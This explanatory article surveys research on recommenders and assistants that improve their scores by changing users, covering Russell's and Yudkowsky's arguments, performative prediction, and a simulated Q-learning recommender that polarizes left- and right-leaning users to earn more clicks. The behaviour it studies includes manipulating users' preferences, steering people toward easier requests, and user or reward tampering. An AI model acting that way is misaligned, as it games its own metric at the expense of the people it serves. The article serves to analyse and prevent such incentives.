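# Learned assistants that make their users more predictable or easier to satisfy

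## What it means to make a person easier to predict or satisfy

Many computer systems learn from the people who use them. A recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees next, learns from clicks and viewing time. A phone keyboard learns which words its owner often types, and a chat assistant learns partly from people's ratings of its answers. Each system has a user model, which is whatever it uses, explicitly or implicitly, to predict what a person will do or approve of. Each also has a score, such as the share of predictions that came true or the number of clicks.

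A system's score for predicting or satisfying a person can rise because the system got better at its job or because the person changed and the job got easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe both routes for a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. They coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that a learner's own outputs cause in its incoming data, including its user population. In news recommendation, they regard changing the readers as a form of cheating, because the designers wanted good predictions about readers as they were.

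### Russell's claim and Yudkowsky's remark

Writers usually cite Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for this idea. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers social-media algorithms that maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell says the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to look for items the user already likes. The platform can then supply items that the user will probably click on.

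A recommender could get more clicks by making its user more predictable. Suppose a reader clicks on exactly one of two kinds of headline each day, sport or politics, with even odds, and the recommender has room for one headline. It gets a click on half the days, whichever it shows. If the reader comes to favour politics nine days in ten, a recommender that shows politics every day gets a click on 90% of days, even though its algorithm has not improved.

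Russell goes much further, saying that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on and listing the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He gives no measurements for either claim in that passage. In April 2021, zdgroff asked for evidence in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* In the post, zdgroff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that current ones do. The post's argument is that changing people is hard, so any gain in predictability would probably be indistinguishable from noise, and it would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

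Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had made a related point by March 2016 on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles. In *User maximization*, he imagines an AI that chooses its policy (its rule for picking actions) to maximize the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If that formula treats the instructions as something the AI can affect, its designers have in effect told it to obtain easier instructions. In a companion page, *User manipulation*, he predicts that, unless someone prevents it, such an AI will expect more success in futures where its user makes easier requests. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time at booking a train and 30% of the time at planning a wedding. Steering the user to ask for the train instead of the wedding raises its expected success rate by 65 percentage points, even though the user still needs the wedding planned.

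Yudkowsky's example doesn't require users to become more predictable. It would work just as well with a user whose requests were erratic but always easy to fulfill. Russell uses both ideas. In the early chapter, users become "more predictable", and in a later one he explains that a machine might modify human preferences to make them "easier to satisfy", using the same click-through case to illustrate this. The two changes often occur together, but one can occur without the other.

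### Predictable, easy to satisfy, easy to decode

Predictability has a standard measure. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*. A 50/50 choice carries 1 bit, a 90/10 choice about 0.47 bits, and a certainty none. Here are five imaginary users who each see one item a day:

| User | Chance of a click | Entropy of the click | Expected clicks in 100 days |
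|---|---|---|---|
| Never clicks | 0% | 0 bits | 0 |
| Seldom clicks | 10% | 0.47 bits | 10 |
| Clicks half the time | 50% | 1 bit | 50 |
| Usually clicks | 90% | 0.47 bits | 90 |
| Always clicks | 100% | 0 bits | 100 |

A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but never satisfied. Such a user is ideal for a system that aims at accurate predictions and the worst possible for one that aims at clicks. A user who clicks 10% of the time and one who clicks 90% of the time have the same entropy, but the second produces nine times as many clicks.

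So Russell's short version of the argument leaves out a condition. Predictability helps a click-maximizer when the uncertainty was about *which* item the person would click on, as with the two headlines. If the uncertainty was about *whether* the person would click at all, removing it helps only if the person will click. Satisfaction can also rise without the person's tastes narrowing. If the reader of sport and politics began clicking on whichever headline appeared, the recommender would get a click every day from a person with broader interests than before.

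*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes the opposite case, in which people become more predictable and nobody is better served. In its fictitious scenario, a platform wants to sell driver risk scores to an insurer. The platform predicts how much each driver in a sample will use its app while driving over the coming week. During that week, it adjusts its notifications to push each driver's use towards the predicted figure. The forecasts look impressively accurate to the insurer, but the notifications have made some of the drivers who were forecast to be dangerous actually dangerous. This is bad for the drivers and for an insurer that wanted to avoid risky ones.

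Shmueli and Tafti analyse the effect of pushing behaviour towards its forecast using the textbook account of prediction error, which splits expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance. Better models and more data reduce bias and variance. Noise, the part of behaviour that the model cannot account for, normally sets a minimum error. Pushing behaviour towards its forecast can reduce error below that minimum, since the error is zero whenever a person does exactly what was forecast. They aim to provide a notation for such strategies, and say they offer no new evidence that platforms use them.

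A person can also be easy or hard to *decode*, depending on how well a machine can tell what they want from their signals. Mutual information measures this as the number of bits by which knowing the signal reduces uncertainty about what the person wants. For example, suppose someone is equally likely to want a lamp on or off and has a button for each. If she always presses the right button, the press carries 1 bit of information about her wish. If she presses the wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the press carries about 0.53 bits. If she always presses "on", anyone can predict the press, but it carries no information about her wish.

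That last case follows from the general rule that a signal cannot carry more information about a wish than the signal's own entropy. If the machine can predict a user's every press, the presses give it no new information. Predictability and decodability therefore conflict at the extreme, although people often casually describe both as the machine "knowing" its user. Being easy to decode doesn't guarantee satisfaction either, because a machine may decode a request perfectly and be unable to fulfil it.

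### What can change: the audience, the wants, the habits

A system's measured performance may improve even if no individual user changes. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory material attracts readers with extreme views and alienates moderate ones. They call this covariate shift, a change in who the users are, as distinct from concept shift, a change in what a given user is interested in.

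Suppose a news service has 100 readers who each see one item a day. Fifty are enthusiasts who click 90% of the time, and fifty are casual readers who click 50% of the time, so the overall click rate is 70%. If half the casual readers leave, the click rate among the remaining readers rises to about 77%, but daily clicks fall from 70 to 57.5. Whether driving readers away improves the service's score therefore depends on whether it measures the click rate or total clicks.

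Now suppose that those 25 casual readers stay and become enthusiasts, raising the overall click rate to 80%. The overall rate would also reach 80% if they kept exactly the same tastes but discovered the menu for choosing topics, saw more of what they had always wanted, and clicked 90% of the time. An engineer with only the overall click rate could not tell whether the readers' wants had changed or they had learned to use a menu, and that difference matters a great deal.

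*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes this difficulty for any recommender that keeps learning as it runs. Its predictions may improve because it has learned more about its users, because the users have changed, or because they have picked up behaviour from the system that happens to raise its score, and these causes are hard to tell apart.

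Even "what a person wants" is hard to define. Russell separates preference *change* from preference *update*, in which someone learns more about a taste they already had. He has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, and a first bite would tell him whether he likes it without changing his taste. The forum post draws a similar line between new information and new wants. Showing someone an unfamiliar YouTube channel may make their next clicks easier to predict simply because they now know the channel exists. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that researchers often use "preferences" to cover beliefs and knowledge as well. The term "preference shift" is deliberately broad and covers any change in what a person wants or chooses, whatever its cause, without implying that anyone did something wrong.

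### What can cause the change: optimization, retraining, adjustment

Russell worries about optimization that *exploits* the change, and whether a system does this depends partly on its algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards usually count somewhat less than immediate ones.

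Suppose a recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click. A calm article has a 60% chance of a click today and doesn't change the reader, so tomorrow's item also has a 60% chance. An inflammatory article has a 50% chance today, but it agitates the reader, and tomorrow's item then has a 90% chance. Over one day, the calm article has the higher expected reward, 0.6 against 0.5. Over two days, weighted equally, the inflammatory article does, 1.4 against 1.2. Researchers call it user tampering when a recommender changes a user's preferences because the change raises its later reward.

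An algorithm can't directly learn to change users in this way if it never connects its current choices with their later clicks. Russell makes this point in an endnote that people who quote the main passage tend to leave out. A simple supervised learner, which fits its predictions to past examples, may not have the effect at all. It may acquire it if engineers use A/B tests, in which they try versions on different groups of users and compare the results. Russell writes that reinforcement learning algorithms and bandit algorithms, a simplified relative, will have the effect if they operate with some representation of the user's state, even just a history of past interactions.

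An assistant that could benefit from changing its users won't necessarily do so. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses causal diagrams to show that a system that maximizes clicks may have an incentive to control its users' opinions, because those opinions lie on a causal path from its choices to its clicks. More emotional users, for example, might be easier to predict. The path shows only that the system has an opportunity to gain clicks this way. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if it actually does. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also distinguishes having an incentive from acting on it.

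A useful test, proposed by a commenter under the forum post, is whether training would still favour a model that recommends extreme political content if that content did *not* make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because such content gets clicks straight away. If so, the change in the user is a side effect, however harmful, and Russell's explanation is wrong.

Side effects can still accumulate through retraining. A model is trained on last month's clicks, which its own recommendations helped produce, and its new recommendations then shape next month's clicks. This can happen without any part of the system planning ahead. It is one form of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the outcomes it predicts.

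Krueger and colleagues built a toy news service in which both this drift and deliberate-looking exploitation appear. Its rules make users more interested in articles similar to those they are shown, and more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them. Ordinary learners changed their users, but when the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the best-scoring of 20 learners over the worst, the user base and the users' interests both shifted faster, and the interests shifted further. They take the extra change as evidence of an incentive to change users, though it comes from a simulation whose rules guaranteed some change.

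People also adjust on their own, often in harmless or plainly useful ways, as when they learn to type. In the two-button example, cutting errors from one press in ten to one in a hundred raises the information in each press from about 0.53 bits to 0.92. A practised typist has become much easier to decode and can still write anything she likes. Similarly, Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* predicts that when a robot must infer what a person wants from their behaviour, the person may act partly to teach the robot, and the two may settle on conventions for communicating. Adjustment is harmful when it makes people give up something they wanted to do, as when someone stops using a word because the dictation software never transcribes it correctly.

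A change in what a person wants can also be welcome. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most real-world systems that operate among people will affect their preferences, intended or not, so banning all influence is not a realistic option. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, and judging a teaching system against a human tutor, who is supposed to change people. Ashton and Franklin would consider which preferences the person wants to have. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but feels he is missing out and would welcome a change.

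## Predictions that change what they predict

If a bank expects a loan applicant to default, it may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such effects, points out that a traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, as when so many drivers take the route an app calls fastest that the route jams. Both are cases of performative prediction. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", performs an action rather than describing one.

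*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) generalizes the bank example into a mathematical framework for forecasts that affect their own outcomes. Researchers can use it to work out when a system would gain by making people more predictable, and whether ordinary training would lead it to do so.

### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. An engineer picks the model with the lowest average loss, a measure of how badly a prediction missed. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a *distribution map*, which assigns to every possible model the data that would appear if someone deployed it. For example, a cautious lending model leads to a different pattern of interest rates and defaults than a generous one.

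A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], where *z* comes from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the data the model brings about, and ℓ for the loss. Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both its predictions and the behaviour it predicts.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An engineer can check stability by comparing rival models on the data the deployed model produced, but to check optimality she has to evaluate each rival on the data that rival would have produced, which she usually can't see without deploying it.

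Companies often deal with shifting data by retraining again and again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this loop converges to a single stable model if people's response to the model is weak enough. Their condition is ε < γ/β:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can move when the model moves by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and so how firmly a set of data pins down the best model.
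- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if that ratio is below 1. If the response is too strong or too abrupt, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 when the forecast is ½ or higher and always 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

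The basic theorem assumes that the engineer sees the whole distribution, but she still ends up close to the stable model if she sees only a large enough sample in every round. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) addresses the harder question of what she can learn about a population when her predictions may have changed the people in her sample, the people outside it, or both.

None of this guarantees that the stable model is a good one.

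### A forecast that the runner can see

Suppose an app shows its user a forecast every evening of how likely she is to go running the next day, and seeing a higher forecast makes her more likely to run. If the app shows a probability *q*, she runs with probability *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*q*. A forecast of 0% leaves her with a 10% chance of running, a forecast of 50% with a 50% chance, and a forecast of 100% with a 90% chance.

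The app's loss is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if she runs and 0 if she doesn't. The average loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is the noise in her behaviour, which is largest when she is equally likely to run or stay at home. The second term is the penalty for a forecast *q* that differs from her true probability *p* of running.

The app starts with a forecast of 60%. She runs on 58% of days, so retraining lowers the forecast to 58%. But when the app shows 58%, she runs on only 56.4% of days, so the next retraining lowers it again.

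| Round | Forecast *q* | True probability *p* | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.2440 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.564 | 0.2462 |
| 3 | 0.564 | 0.551 | 0.2475 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.2500 |

Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%. At 50%, the forecast equals her true probability, so the model stops changing. The forecast's error there is 0.25, the highest that any forecast could get in this example.

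An engineer might well miss the problem, because every round of retraining looks like an improvement. On the data from round 1, changing the forecast from 60% to 58% cuts the error from 0.2440 to 0.2436. But once the app shows the new forecast, the runner becomes slightly harder to predict and the error rises to 0.2462.

If the engineer instead chose *q* for its total effect, she would pick 0% or 100%. With a forecast of 100%, the user runs on 90% of days. With a forecast of 0%, the user stays at home on 90% of days. The error is 0.10 in both cases. Either forecast makes the user 90% predictable and reduces the entropy of her behaviour from 1 bit to about 0.47. The app exaggerates when it shows 100% for something that happens 90% of the time, but the total error still falls because the user's behaviour is less noisy.

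### How much influence it takes

The number 0.8 in this example measures the app's influence. Replace it with *a* and keep 50% as the forecast that confirms itself, so that *p* = 0.5 + *a*(*q* − 0.5). The noise is then 0.25 − *a*²(*q* − 0.5)², and the penalty for the gap between forecast and probability is (1 − *a*)²(*q* − 0.5)². Added together, they give

error = 0.25 + (1 − 2*a*)(*q* − 0.5)²

If *a* is below ½, the last term is positive and the best forecast is 50%. If *a* is above ½, the last term is negative and the error falls as the forecast moves away from 50%.

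| Influence *a* | Chance of a run after a 100% forecast | Error at a forecast of 50% | Error at a forecast of 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

In the row for 0.4, a forecast of 100% makes the runner more predictable, because she now runs on 70% of days, but the app's error goes up. The app can push her only by showing an extreme forecast, which is then too far from the truth. If it could push her to 70% with reminders and then forecast 70%, its error would be 0.21, lower than where it started. So the threshold of ½ applies only when the forecast is also the means of influence. With a separate means, like the notifications in Shmueli and Tafti's story about drivers, even weak influence can reduce the error.

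For squared error, the ratio γ/β is 1 and the sensitivity is *a*, so retraining converges whenever *a* is below 1. When *a* is between ½ and 1, it converges to the worst possible forecast. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that this can happen even when the loss is well behaved. They constructed a problem whose performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ) times the squared size of θ and whose only stable model is at zero. When ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining still converges to zero, but zero maximizes the performative risk. Allowing larger θ can make the gap between the stable model and the best one arbitrarily large.

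Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within a distance of 2*L*ε/γ of each other, where *L* is how fast the loss can change with the data. Miller and colleagues point out that this bound is often too loose to be useful. For the runner, the bound is 0.8, but no forecast is more than 0.5 away from the midpoint.

Most people don't start at 50/50, and an existing lean changes the result. Perdomo and colleagues work this out for a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Their formulas can be applied to a hypothetical runner who would go out on 60% of days if she saw a forecast of 50%, and whose chance of running rises by 0.2 points for every point the forecast goes above that. Retraining settles at a forecast of 62.5%, which matches her behaviour. The lowest error comes from a forecast of 66.7%, although she then runs on only 63.3% of days. Exaggerating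 an existing lean therefore reduces the error even when influence is well below ½, but only slightly, from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

Plain retraining, then, moves towards a forecast that its own effects confirm, and has no built-in tendency to make people more predictable. In one case it left the runner as unpredictable as she could be, and in the other it made her slightly more predictable than before. The tendency appears when a person or an algorithm chooses between models by their results after deployment. Miller and colleagues propose such a method, in which the learner estimates how people respond to different models and picks the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. Their goal of more accurate predictions is reasonable, but the method doesn't distinguish between lowering risk by understanding people better and lowering it by changing them.

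### Forecasting and steering

The forecast errors for the runner are the same at 0% and 100%, so squared error does not favour the forecast that gets her out of the house. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes a tension between forecasting outcomes accurately and steering people towards good ones. Its example is the early-warning systems that American school districts use to identify students who may not graduate. If a warning is correct and the school responds well, the student graduates, and a district that judged the system only by its accuracy would count the warning as a mistake.

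One could instead use a loss of 1 − *y*, where *y* is 1 if the student graduates and 0 otherwise. That loss ignores the forecast and is lowest when everyone graduates. Kim and Perdomo point out that a designer who fixes one loss before training has chosen between these goals, perhaps without noticing. They propose learning a model of how likely each outcome is under each possible decision, using data in which the decisions were random. Anyone can then use that model to find a near-optimal decision rule for any loss in a set, including conflicting ones. Their method requires that decisions affect only people's outcomes, not the model's input features, such as past test scores. It also leaves the choice of goal to whoever uses the model, so the same model that helps a school raise graduation rates could serve someone who wanted predictable students.

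An outsider often could not tell from the records that forecasts had been shaping behaviour. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people could react to a public forecast in ways that defeated it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence outcomes and still match them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed how to find such forecasts efficiently, even when people respond to them in abrupt ways.

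Perdomo's standard is stricter than getting the average right. It compares the real outcomes with fake ones made by tossing a coin weighted to each forecast. The forecasts pass if no test in a chosen collection can distinguish the two sets. To produce such forecasts, he uses algorithms that stay calibrated (events they forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time) even when an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. They therefore also work when a person merely reacts to the forecast.

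Passing the tests doesn't make a forecast good. In Perdomo's counterexample, the true probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below when it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but a random mixture of 50% and slightly over 50% passes every test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Its error is about 0.25, the worst possible here, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would have an error of 0.01. Someone who looked only at the record would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had no influence and that the person had no habits.

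### Measuring how far a platform can move people

Detecting influence requires comparing what people do with what they would have done if the platform had acted differently. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) turns this comparison into a measure. Given a group of people, a set of actions a firm could take and a way of measuring distance between data points, it calculates how far each action would be expected to move each person's data, averaged over the group. The firm's *performative power* is the largest of these averages. An investigator can estimate it without knowing the firm's goals, and measuring the effect of any single action gives a lower bound.

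Hardt and colleagues distinguish fitting a model to existing data, which they call ex-ante optimization, from ex-post optimization, which counts the effect of deployment. A firm can do the latter by running the A/B tests that Russell singled out and keeping whichever version scores best. It doesn't need an elaborate theory of human behaviour, because the scores reflect each version's total effects. Hardt and colleagues mention that a firm could steer people towards more predictable behaviour, for instance by rewarding video makers for consistency so that their audiences are easier to forecast, but they don't document a case.

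They also prove that ex-post optimization can reduce a firm's performative risk by at most 4*LP* compared with ordinary training, where *P* is the firm's performative power and *L* is again how fast the loss can change with the data. So a firm with little power over people has little to gain from steering them, though a firm with more power may also gain little. For example, the app with an influence of 0.4 can move its runner by 20 percentage points from a forecast of 50%, but it gains nothing by doing so with forecasts alone.

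Competition also changes the outcome in their models. In one, people split evenly among many firms, so no single firm can move them much. As the number of firms grows, the market approaches a performatively stable point. If the firms collude, they choose a performatively optimal one, as a monopoly would. In the runner's case, many small apps would end up forecasting 50%, while a single dominant app would do best by showing her 0% or 100%. In another model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes have no performative power at equilibrium, while a monopoly has the most when it can tailor its decisions to each person. These are theorems about simplified markets, and real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes.

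In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment to measure the power of search engines. They were interested in the Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers used a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random, for example by swapping the top two. The extension recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

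Google's first result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half, close to what the Commission had reported for Britain. On pages where a shopping box naturally appeared, moving the first result down one place, combined with the ads and boxes, cut its clicks by 66%. The researchers recruited the volunteers through personal contacts, so the exact figures may not apply to all Google users, but an effect this large is hard to attribute to chance.

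Whichever result the extension put at the top got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable. An engineer who sorted results by clicks and retrained would tend to keep whatever order she started with, and could take the clicks as proof that it was right. Google's order wasn't arbitrary, though, because its first choice drew more clicks in the top position than the other results did when the extension put them there.

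The experiment measured where clicks went, not whether people became more predictable. Its analysis also assumes that seeing one rearranged page doesn't change how a person responds to later searches, so it can't show a lasting preference shift. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues similarly assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, so it can't represent a reader whose tastes drift a little further every month. To study a system that could exploit such a drift, researchers need a model in which people's responses depend on their history, as in reinforcement learning for recommenders.

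## Recommenders that learn to change their users

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Kasirzadeh and Evans used this framework to ask when a recommender would learn to change its users to get more clicks later, and named this behaviour user tampering. Inspired by their work, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) studies recommenders deliberately built to push opinions.

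### Recommending as a decision process

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, the state is a record of what the recommender has shown a user and what the user clicked on. An action is a recommendation, and each click earns a reward. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, which here depends on how likely the user is to click.

Two users with identical records can respond differently to the next article. Suppose Ana and Ben have each seen four political articles and clicked on two, Ana because she follows politics and Ben because he was bored on a train. To allow for this, the model includes a hidden variable for each user's preferences. The recommender never observes it directly, but it determines how likely the user is to click on each kind of article.

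Each recommendation can also change that hidden variable. When the recommender shows Ben a political article, he either clicks or doesn't, but he may also become more or less interested in politics, which changes how likely he is to click on each later recommendation.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find such incentives with a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for each decision, each source of reward and each other relevant variable, such as the user's opinions. Arrows show which variables can affect which others, and what the system knows when it decides.

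Their definition of an instrumental control incentive rests on a thought experiment. Keep the system's best decision, but give one variable *X* the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. If the expected reward changes, for every optimal policy, then the system has an instrumental control incentive on *X*:

E[*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

Here *U* is the total reward, and both averages take into account what the system observes before deciding.

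In the earlier example, the inflammatory article got 1.4 expected clicks over two days, against 1.2 for the calm one, because agitating the reader raised the chance of a click on the second day from 60% to 90%. If the inflammatory article had left her as calm as the other one would have, it would have got only 1.1. Because this total differs from 1.4, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her mood.

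An instrumental control incentive can exist even when the best policy does not agitate the reader. Suppose agitation raises tomorrow's chance to only 65%. The calm article now gets more clicks, 1.2 compared with 1.15. But a calm article that somehow left the reader agitated would get 1.25, so her mood still affects the reward and the incentive is present by definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this incentive from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. The incentive concerns only whether control over the variable would make a difference to an agent already acting optimally.

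Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. The theorem covers problems with a single decision, although choosing a whole policy in advance can count as one. An engineer can apply it without knowing any probabilities, but can't use it to determine how strong the incentive is.

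In the recommender's diagram, one chain runs from a recommendation to the user's record of clicks and then to the reward. Designers want the system to use this chain, because it lets the recommender earn reward by showing people what they already like. User tampering is possible because a second chain runs from a recommendation to the user's preferences, then to later clicks and the reward.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

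In one of their two definitions, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences, meaning that it can affect them and that doing so raises its expected reward. A chain in the diagram is necessary for this but not sufficient, because a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*).

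A recommender *exploits* user tampering if its learned policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a similar test for extreme political content.

A researcher with a simulator can run this comparison by switching off the effect on preferences and retraining, but a company can't do that with its real users. The definition is also broader than the word "tampering" suggests. A recommender that learned to hold back gory videos because they put people off news altogether would count as exploiting tampering, since it would differ from one trained without the effect on preferences.

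### Why it isn't reward tampering

Changing a user looks at first like reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that scores it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Two squares are switches that determine whether diamonds and rocks earn or lose points. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both switches to "earn" and then pushes everything into the goal area. They also say that if Russell's hypothesis about social media is true, current algorithms already tamper with their reward process.

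Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree with that classification. A recommender's rule for awarding points stays the same, at one point per click, even when the user changes. The user is part of the environment, and the environment produces clicks at a different rate after the change. They therefore treat user tampering as tampering with *transitions*.

Several remedies for reward tampering depend on this distinction. One has the agent treat the correct reward function as an unknown fact and use people's feedback only as evidence about it. Another has the agent use the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a harmless default policy. These remedies assume that the hidden facts behind the reward carry no information about what will happen next in the environment.

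A recommender can't meet that condition, since the hidden facts are the user's preferences, which determine what the user will click on next. Removing the connection would leave the recommender without feedback on its past recommendations, so it couldn't learn to recommend anything.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't need that assumption. They would reward a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user *predicts*, so that changing the real user earns it no reward. To keep the effects of earlier posts out of the predictions, engineers could train the user model to estimate how many clicks each post would get if it appeared on its own.

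Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that this could work in theory but doubt that anyone knows how to build a good enough model. The model would also have to keep up with changes that the recommender didn't cause. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a system using an old model will keep showing her very little of it. Other proposals penalize the preference shifts that a recommender causes, or remove only the causal paths that run through preferences.

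### A simulation with five political users

To see whether a learner would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 political recommendations in a row. Each time it picks one of three sources, which are left-wing, centrist and right-wing. They created five users with different starting chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
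|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Users change according to one rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, her chance of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. When a right-wing user sees a left-wing item, her chance of clicking on right-wing items changes in the same way. The researchers capped click probabilities at 75% so that nobody would click on everything.

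Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and corrects the estimates with experience. Commercial systems more often combine Q-learning with a neural network. They used the basic version because it provably converges to the policy that earns the most reward, whereas a neural network might converge to a harmless policy even if tampering earned more. They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user.

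With left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases:

1. During roughly the first quarter, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing items, and the responses revealed what kind of user it was dealing with.
2. During the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing items, even though few of them got clicks.
3. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing items to a user who had become much more likely to click on them.

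The policy treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. It also carried over to four users who weren't in the training, including an "extreme left" user who started with a 50% chance of clicking on left-wing items and 5% on anything else.

The recommender mostly showed the centrist user content she already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that it targeted the users it could influence rather than polarizing everyone. In the simulation, opposing content affects only left-wing and right-wing users, so there was nothing to gain from trying to change the centrist.

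### When the investment pays

The arithmetic for the strong-left user shows why the second phase is worthwhile. If the recommender shows her only left-wing items, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose instead that it spends the first *k* recommendations on right-wing items, which she clicks on 10% of the time, and that this raises her chance of clicking on left-wing items to the 75% cap. The expected total is then

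0.1*k* + 0.75(30 − *k*) = 22.5 − 0.65*k*

This is more than 12 for any *k* up to 16. The recommender could spend over half the session showing items she mostly ignores and still get slightly more clicks, 12.1 instead of 12.

The number of items needed to reach the cap depends on how strongly each one affects her. The next table assumes that every right-wing item multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing items by the same factor, and that the recommender already has correct information about what kind of user she is.

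| Effect of each right-wing item | Best number to show first | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| +2% | 0 | 12.0 |
| +5% | 12 | 14.1 |
| +10% | 7 | 17.9 |
| +20% | 4 | 19.9 |

These are relative increases, so +10% raises a 40% chance to 44%. If the increase is below about 2.6% per item, polarizing her brings no net gain. At +5%, the best plan stops just short of the cap, because one more right-wing item would lose more than it gained.

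A one-step learner, which counts only the next click, shows the left-wing item every time because it has a 40% chance of a click, against 10% for the right-wing item. Even a learner that plans ahead needs a long enough session to make up for the clicks it expects to lose at first. With an effect of +10%, showing a single right-wing item first increases the expected number of clicks only if the session has at least nine items.

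Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a crude alternative, which recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. They find it worrying that training kept arriving at the tampering policy even though this apparently safer one earned similar rewards. But the alternative also polarizes people by accident, because about three of its ten random recommendations would come from the opposing side. The small difference in reward therefore doesn't show how well a recommender could do if it left its users' preferences alone.

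### Do people react like the simulated users?

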